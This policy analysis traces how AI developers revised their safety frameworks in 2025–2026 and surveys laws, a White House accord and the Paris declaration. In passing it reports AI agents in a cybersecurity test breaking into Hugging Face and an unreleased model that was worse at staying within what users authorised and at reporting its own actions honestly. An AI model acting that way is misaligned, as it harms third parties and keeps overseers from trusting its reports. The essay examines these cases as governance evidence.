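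*Here & Now*, a programme that NPR produces with the Boston station WBUR, covered a study that found leading developers had weakened their promises. The summary in WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) identifies the study as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

The Future of Life Institute's staff gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. The seven outside reviewers then graded each of the nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area and wrote reasons for the grades. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

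The institute kept 35 indicators from its late-2025 edition, so the two sets of grades are roughly comparable. Overall grades fell for OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, rose for Meta, and stayed the same for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. Mistral was new to the index.

Reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back" on pausing, but its grade in that edition stayed at C+ because only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. The evidence that companies weakened their policies is therefore the reviewers' reading of them, not the grades. The reviewers described a "moving goalpost" and noted that some companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

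The change in the wording of Anthropic's promise supports the critics. The case against OpenAI is less clear because its 2025 framework still required a halt at the Critical level. But the framework also removed the fixed limit on releases and added the clause about rivals. Tegmark chairs the institute, so his 2025 criticism and the institute's review are not fully independent.

Anthropic and OpenAI revised their safety protocols openly, publishing the new texts with change logs. WBUR's description of the companies as having "quietly backed away" from safety protocols is therefore misleading about these two. Their revisions also differ from the Japanese government's handling of nuclear-armed ships, which involved decades of denials.

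The reviewers also credited companies with improvements. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation and models used inside the company, and Meta had described its risks in more detail. In the months before the review, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But no company offered to stop first, and the institute pointed out that a pause would require several companies in different countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms they could verify.

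### Restraint after the review

The most visible restraint came after the review's cut-off date. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded automated monitoring, which used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored activity used.

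OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the pause as keeping a promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing "We always said we would take action" if a model's abilities outstripped progress on safety. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

The framework probably shaped part of the response. OpenAI had defined a critical level of cybersecurity risk in 2023, and the determination on 7 August led to monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. The two-week pause is weaker evidence because it followed the break-in. A company whose software had just attacked another company had good reason to stop and check, whatever its framework required.

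OpenAI's conduct also did not fully match what it had written. In 2025 it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, apparently before the company had published the update.

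The 2025 text also required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the largest training run on 28 August. It may have considered those controls sufficient, but the framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the lower High level, so outsiders had no published standard for checking this. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals in either statement.

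### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI had been expected to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within the scope of what users had authorised and the other about how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

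The published framework is unlikely to have forced this decision. Deception is not one of the dangers that OpenAI tracks in the 2025 version, which discusses it mainly as a problem for safeguards. For a model as capable as Astra, OpenAI must show that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could not cause severe harm. Good behaviour in tests is one way to show this, but the company may also rely on close monitoring or on limiting what the model can do. So OpenAI could probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra with tighter monitoring and still claimed to follow the framework. The framework also does not require a new model to behave at least as well as the last one.

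OpenAI's more recent statements are a likelier influence. In August it had announced that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. In September it had called the first Astra its "most aligned model to date", which would have made a more deceptive successor embarrassing. It also described a new process under which the company could not use that model even internally if it failed an alignment evaluation. But none of these statements specified what result a model needed for release, so "the bar" seems to have been an internal standard that OpenAI tightened after the break-in.

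OpenAI had other reasons for caution, since another incident could have harmed its reputation while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody outside the company can say how much this mattered, and the account of the failed tests is OpenAI's own. The episode is good evidence that a developer can voluntarily hold back a commercially important model, but weak evidence that a published promise made it do so. Similarly, Japan's defence spending stayed near 1% of national output for decades after the cabinet had dropped the ceiling.

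Anthropic provides a better example of a published promise changing conduct. In May 2025 it activated its third AI Safety Level, which included filters designed to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with its policy. It applied safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the relevant threshold. This is also a company's account of itself, but the safeguards match what the policy required, and Anthropic could have used its uncertainty as an excuse to wait. However, it described the costs as reasonable and warned that higher levels might be different.

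### Learning or retreat

Anthropic and OpenAI both call their policies living documents, and they have good reasons to revise them. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mainly chat programs. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks by themselves, so rules written for the older systems might miss the most serious risks. A company that could never change its promises would also be tempted to make them vaguer from the start.

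If a company changes a rule because of something it learned, it should be able to say what it learned about its models or safeguards and how that explains the new rule. Some revisions meet this standard. OpenAI had good reason to replace its method for checking safeguards after discovering that the method was flawed, and Anthropic had good reason to rely less on fixed thresholds because it had difficulty interpreting biological tests. Learning should also sometimes lead to stricter rules, as it did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

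Other revisions do poorly on the same test. OpenAI's better method for checking safeguards does not explain why the company made independent audits optional. Google cited international competition when it dropped its weapons pledge, and did not claim to have found that AI weapons were safer than it had thought in 2018.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is the hardest case. The company writes that it recognised from the start that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one developer alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time they were needed. By 2026 it had learned that this help was not coming soon. Publishing that was more honest than leaving in place a promise it no longer expected to honour, but the lack of government help did not make dangerous models any safer. Anthropic still recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case for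 safety at each threshold, so its view of what safety requires seems to have changed less than its willingness to act alone.

The timing supports both readings. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. This gave the public an early warning, but it also meant that the company withdrew the promise before keeping it became expensive. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", reasoning that investors would not tolerate promises that reduced returns. Model Republic's critical essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes both the prediction and the reasoning.

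Their prediction fits Google's pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause better than it fits the rest of the record. Anthropic accepted the burdens of its third safety level and gave up a Pentagon contract. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, though it restarted its largest training run within weeks. But none of these decisions required a developer to stop for long while a less careful competitor overtook it. Anthropic's original promise would have required that, and the company withdrew it before the situation arose.

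## 2025 and 2026: laws around the pledges, and new pledges in place of laws

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A California law on safety frameworks had been in force for almost eight weeks, but it did not prevent the withdrawal. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, while letting them choose most of their commitments and change them later.

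### How California made companies' own rules enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Here, a catastrophe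 is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are sufficient.

The words "comply with" make a company's own framework legally binding. If a large developer breaks its framework, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids the company from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, unless it made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds. It protects employees from retaliation for reporting serious dangers, which matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company is keeping its rules.

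SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its framework without announcing a change, but it allows the company to revise the framework. After a material change, the company must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general does not have to approve the change, and the public may learn of it only after it takes effect. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires a new version of its policy to be public by the day it takes effect.

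The fine is also tiny for these companies. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A public court finding that a developer had ignored its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

A company can also limit which of its promises the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The penalty for breaking a framework probably applies only to the compliance framework. SB 53 also forbids misleading the public about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could still be liable for misleading statements in the voluntary policy.

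In an early accusation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for a model with High cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Fortune reported both positions. The accusation is not a legal finding, but it shows why a precise framework is now riskier to publish than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues had already found vague wording in companies' frameworks from before the law, and SB 53 may give companies a reason to keep that wording.

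### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model. The legislature's version of June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the bill in December 2025. The act now mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

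Congress could override both state laws. The Trump administration and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for most technology bills, have favoured doing so, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties apply even if a company withdraws all its safety promises.

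The voluntary part is the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act, while those that don't have to show this some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a company to write a safety framework and give it, and any later updates, to the Commission's AI Office. The company can still rewrite its framework, but the office can ask whether the new version satisfies the act.

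| Law | What makes a safety promise enforceable | Can the company change the promise? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer must follow the framework it publishes | Yes, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same duty | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
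| EU AI Act | Duties apply with or without a promise; the code is one way to show compliance | It can change its framework, but not its duties under the act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US consumer law | The promise misleads customers about something important to them | Yes, openly and for the future | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking the order |

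The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026.

### When a broken promise is deception

The last row of the table describes a much older law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who behave reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

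The FTC has often used this rule against companies that broke voluntary promises, especially about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of sharing information that users had been told they could keep private. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct. When the FTC later accused it of breaking the order, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. No statute had required Facebook to make the original privacy promises, but once it had made them, it could not legally keep advertising them while breaking them.

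State law can reach further. After critics accused Nike of tolerating bad conditions in its suppliers' factories, the company defended its record in press releases and letters. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a campaigner could sue over those statements as commercial speech, even though they were made in a public debate. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

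An AI developer that promised to test every model before release and then skipped the tests would fit this pattern well, but most AI pledges fit it less closely. Many promise only effort, which makes them hard to prove false, and a business customer may never have relied on them. The people a dangerous model might harm are often not the developer's customers. A company can also avoid most of the risk by openly changing its policy.

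Companies that sell shares to the public must also follow rules against misleading investors, which may push them to disclose dangers rather than promise safety. Anthropic warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. It also said it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Such warnings make it harder for an investor to claim later that the company hid the risk.

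In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. The investigation had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation or decided to allege one.

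California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The unproven claim is mainly about OpenAI's conduct, and a developer that had never made a pledge could face the same one.

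Private plaintiffs had already brought a class action over the break-in. They say it violated California's computer fraud law and that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. Duball links the second argument to SB 53, but the rule against that defense is in a different California law, AB 316. The plaintiffs don't need to prove that OpenAI broke a pledge.

### The White House accord and its four points

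On 29 September 2026, the first anniversary of SB 53's signing, President Donald Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House. Developers had recently disclosed a run of incidents in which their models hacked outside systems, and some developers, led by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were calling for a slower pace. That evening Trump posted a one-page agreement titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he also called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", which here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

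The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The text begins from the idea that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out what it calls four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

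1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as it intends) during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
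4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and follows up on the problems they find.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the same wording for the first two points.

The accord's design closely resembles the way American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. It is sensible because it gives an engineer who finds a problem several routes to someone who can act on it. But unlike a financial auditor, who measures accounts against standards the company did not write, the accord's auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked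 as designed.

The accord is more definite than the 2023 White House commitments about who inside and outside a company should check its work, but it provides for less public disclosure. The 2023 text included public reporting, whereas under the accord the auditors' reports go to a board committee. The accord's four points also set no level of danger at which a company must stop, although all six companies had already accepted such limits in the Seoul commitments, at thresholds they chose themselves.

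Amazon and Microsoft, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the lunch.

According to Roll Call, the accord's wording is that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. This leaves legislation possible but makes nobody responsible for preparing it. In 2023, by contrast, the companies intended their commitments to give way to regulation. On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", and he asked Congress to put the new name into law.

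### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters the agreement was "morally binding". According to Duball, nobody announced a way to enforce it. When asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models, and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could catch anyone who used the models for harm. The FTC, which he did not mention, was already investigating two of the signatories.

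Trump did promise some supervision. He said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement within days, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump described its job as coordinating federal policy so that America keeps its lead and everyone benefits, which is very different from checking whether six companies have appointed auditors. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

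The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). If the period runs from that date, it ends in mid-February 2027. The task force asked a council of presidential science advisers to report on three kinds of AI risk, including "model control and accountability". The report could lead to rules with more force than the accord, but the task force had not promised any.

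### What happened in the Senate that day

Earlier on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have imposed some of the same checks by law. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

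Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected, so the bill failed without a vote to show how many senators supported it. A senator who uses this procedure on a disputed bill usually expects an objection and wants to put it on the record.

Cruz said that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He described AI as a race with China and said Congress should not rush to legislate. He was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled, and that it was unclear whether senators could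 introduce a bill before the November elections.

Other Republicans were more open to rules. Thom Tillis of North Carolina suggested that the industry could help design a certification scheme, perhaps like the international standards for quality management. Josh Hawley of Missouri called in The Washington Post for mandatory testing before release and planned a bill to make AI companies legally liable. Neither idea had the support of the White House or the House leadership. Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican who had been at the lunch, said that advances in the technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. He offered no bill, but praised the companies' principles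 and promised "steady hands at the wheel".

Like the Japanese ministers who were asked for a non-nuclear law, Johnson gave a declared policy as a reason not to legislate. Japan's governments had been declaring their policy for years, however, while Johnson was relying on an agreement a few hours old. The accord itself probably did not stop Warner's bill, because Cruz had his own objections and the Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed.

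### Who thought the accord was enough

The White House treated the accord as an achievement in itself. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Huang said innovation and safety did not conflict. The signatories from Meta and Anthropic were more reserved. Zuckerberg said "this isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

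Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord aimed to balance regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on model safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There is a reasonable case for this view, since six competitors accepted outside assessment in a single day while the Senate could not agree on a bill, and rules about monitoring autonomous agents may need frequent changes.

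The main objection was about incentives. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their market value. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger, because the public bears the harm from their unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve.

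A New York Times report published on the day of the signing supported the critics. The newspaper had seen company emails suggesting that OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing and dismissed staff warnings about security, months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI already had employees who noticed the danger, but they lacked the power to make executives listen. The accord's second point requires companies to "empower" a team of such employees but doesn't let the team delay a release.

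### Signs of compliance

By early December the accord was ten weeks old, and it was hard for outsiders to tell whether signatories were complying. The four points do not require a company to name its auditor or publish the results, so the public might see no difference between a signatory that carried out all four and one that ignored them.

NPR noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, or had previously promised to. OpenAI, for example, has had a board committee on safety and security since 2024. The committee fulfils a promise in the accord, but the accord did not cause OpenAI to create it. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty attributing companies' conduct to their pledges when they scored the 2023 commitments.

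OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is not evidence of compliance either, since the company confirmed it the day before the signing. On the day of the signing, Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on television that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The accord has no provision on pacing, so if OpenAI keeps to that statement, it will do more than the accord requires.

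### The Paris declaration

Six weeks later, on 9 November, a different group of governments and companies signed a text in Paris. News reports called it the Paris Call, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full wording. It lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies as signatories. The Next Web had counted six countries and ten companies, perhaps from an earlier list. Of the six companies in the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed. The other seven corporate signatories include Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Neither the American nor the Chinese government took part.

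The declaration covers much more than the accord. Its signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare them. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. If the signatories keep these promises, the public should see some results, which the accord does not guarantee.

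As in 2023, some promises are worded more strongly than others. Developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms but only "recognize the importance" of rigorous internal testing and of reporting lines that protect researchers. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the same sentence qualifies this again with "as appropriate" and limits it to existing practices. On incident reports, they see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text contains no deadline and no common limit on risk. The Next Web reported that a safety group thought it was too weak to be effective.

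Its strongest sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This adds little in the EU, where the AI Act already binds companies. In the United States, Congress had passed no such standards for frontier models, so companies had little to comply with at the federal level. The sentence would matter more if an American agency recognised a voluntary standard, because Anthropic and OpenAI would then have promised to follow it without a new law.

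Japan signed the declaration while its own cabinet was considering an exception to the third non-nuclear principle.

### Limits that would bind rivals too

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

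The proposal addresses one of Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause, because under a shared limit no participant would have to stop alone. Britain's Fair Wages Resolution also bound competitors alike, but the British government enforced it through contracts that companies wanted. Altman and Brockman had no comparable reward to offer a rival. American antitrust law could also be an obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

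A limit also needs a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of these errors, so a lower score means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

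Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that has tended to fall as models have become more capable. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

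The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company at the perplexity limit could keep training this way without breaking the agreement. Companies could also game the limit, because the score depends on which text they use for the test. If the text is public, a developer can train its model to do badly on it, and if each company uses private text, nobody else can check the result. Newspapers could check Japan's 1% ceiling on defence spending, but they could not check a limit on an unreleased model. That would require an inspector with access to the model, and the companies had not yet agreed on who the inspector would be.

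## What carries over from a parliament's resolution to a company's pledge

An inspector can catch a government or company that breaks a promise, and can also give one that wants to escape a promise a reason to change it openly, since a secret breach would probably come out. Japanese governments hid their tolerance of nuclear-armed ships for decades, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI published the new versions of their safety frameworks. A simple model of the choice between hiding a breach and changing the promise openly helps to explain the difference.

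### Keep, break or rewrite

The model is a device for comparing the two records, not a finding from the research literature. Suppose a promiser would gain *G* by doing something its promise rules out. It has three options:

- **Keep the promise.** This yields 0.
- **Commit a silent breach.** This yields *G* − *pL* on average, where *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach and *L* is what the promiser then loses.
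- **Revise the promise openly.** This yields *G* − *R*, where *R* is the cost of revising, such as public criticism or the effort of getting approval.

The table works through three cases with invented numbers, taking *L* as 100 and *R* as 30.

| Case | Keep | Silent breach | Open revision | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, poor checks (*G* = 10, *p* = 0.05) | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 30 = −20 | Silent breach |
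| Small gain, good checks (*G* = 10, *p* = 0.5) | 0 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 10 − 30 = −20 | Keep |
| Large gain, good checks (*G* = 60, *p* = 0.5) | 0 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 60 − 30 = 30 | Open revision |

A promiser keeps its promise only if *G* is smaller than both *pL* and *R*. Otherwise, whatever the size of *G*, it breaks the promise silently if *pL* is less than *R* and revises it openly if *pL* is more. With these numbers, the promiser switches from silent breach to open revision when the chance of detection passes 30%. Better checks beyond that point don't make the promise stronger, because a promiser with more than 30 to gain will revise it openly.

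The port calls fit this pattern. Nobody outside the American military could prove what a ship carried, so *pL* was low. Ministers feared losing the bases if they changed the policy openly, so *R* was high. With a safety framework, anyone can compare the old and new texts, and a rewrite brings a developer little more than some bad press.

The fit is weak evidence, though, because nobody has measured these quantities and one could choose values afterwards to explain almost any outcome. The AI record may also look more open than it is. Silent breaches stay out of the record until someone finds them, and Japan's government took fifty years to confirm the arrangement of 1960. The White House commitments are little more than three years old.

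The risk of being caught also depends on how long the promiser expects to stay in charge. If the chance of detection is 5% a year, the cumulative chance passes one half after 14 years, but a leader who leaves after two years faces only about a 10% chance of being caught in office. Japan changed prime ministers about every two years on average, so each could reasonably hope that a successor would have to answer for the ships. A founder who expects to run an AI company for ten years would face about a 40% chance, so on this point a company may have more reason for caution than a cabinet.

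### Why choose a promise without legal force?

Research on international agreements explains why anyone would want a promise that is easy to break or revise. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts an influential account published in 2000 by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international institutions. Abbott and Snidal rate agreements by how precise their rules are, whether they create a legal obligation, and whether a third party has the power to interpret and enforce them. An agreement that is weak on any of these dimensions is "soft law".

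Japan's 1971 resolution and the White House commitments of 2023 were both weak on precision, legal obligation, and outside interpretation or enforcement. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was much more precise, but it created no legal obligation and left its interpretation to the company. California's SB 53 adds a legal obligation and an enforcer, but it doesn't make the companies' texts more precise.

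Soft law is easier to negotiate than a treaty, and groups with different aims can agree on it more easily, as Japan's political parties did in November 1971. It also lets them learn and adjust when they are uncertain about the future. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for revising its tests.

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010) offers two further explanations, which correspond roughly to *L* and *R*. The first is that penalties between states usually destroy value. A state that breaks a treaty loses some of its reputation, but its partner does not gain what it loses. A binding agreement prevents some violations but increases the loss from the rest, so parties that expect some violations anyway may prefer a softer text.

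Their other explanation is that soft law makes rules easier to change. A state may break a rule to exploit its partners, or because the rule no longer works and it wants everyone to move to a better one. Under a soft agreement, a state loses less by doing either. States will choose a soft agreement when they expect to gain more from the improvements than they lose to exploitation.

This applies only partly to AI developers. When a company relaxes its own framework, it benefits from faster releases, while much of the added risk falls on people who had no say in the change. A low *R* therefore makes it easier to correct a bad rule, but also to abandon a good one.

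Guzman and Meyer also observe that large private companies seldom leave an important final agreement unenforceable, and use non-binding texts mainly as letters of intent before signing a contract. Developers that make voluntary pledges behave more like states in this respect. One reason may be that when a company makes a pledge to the public, there is no other party to insist on a contract. When Britain's government did insist, under the Fair Wages Resolution, its contractors accepted binding terms.

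### Can outsiders check what the promiser does?

International inspectors check Japan's nuclear materials, but nobody could inspect American warships for nuclear weapons, and the known breaches involved the ships. Similarly, anyone could see which AI companies had published their pledged frameworks by the Seoul deadline, but outsiders couldn't tell whether companies that said little about protecting their model weights were protecting them badly.

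Wang and colleagues consider the lack of any way to monitor the White House commitments "a key design flaw". Developers could partly fix this themselves by publishing more. Each of the three points on weight security was earned by at least one company through what it had published, which suggests to the researchers that others could disclose more without helping thieves. Japan's ministers did not have that option, because whether a ship carried nuclear weapons was the United States' secret. A developer controls most of the evidence about its own conduct, so it has less excuse for withholding it.

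Detecting a violation matters only if it has consequences. Some scholars of treaties argue that transparency deters violations even without a penalty, because discovery reduces what the violator can gain. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe this view in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) but dispute its broader conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. The argument about deterrence makes sense for an arms treaty, where a state that discovers cheating can build more weapons in response.

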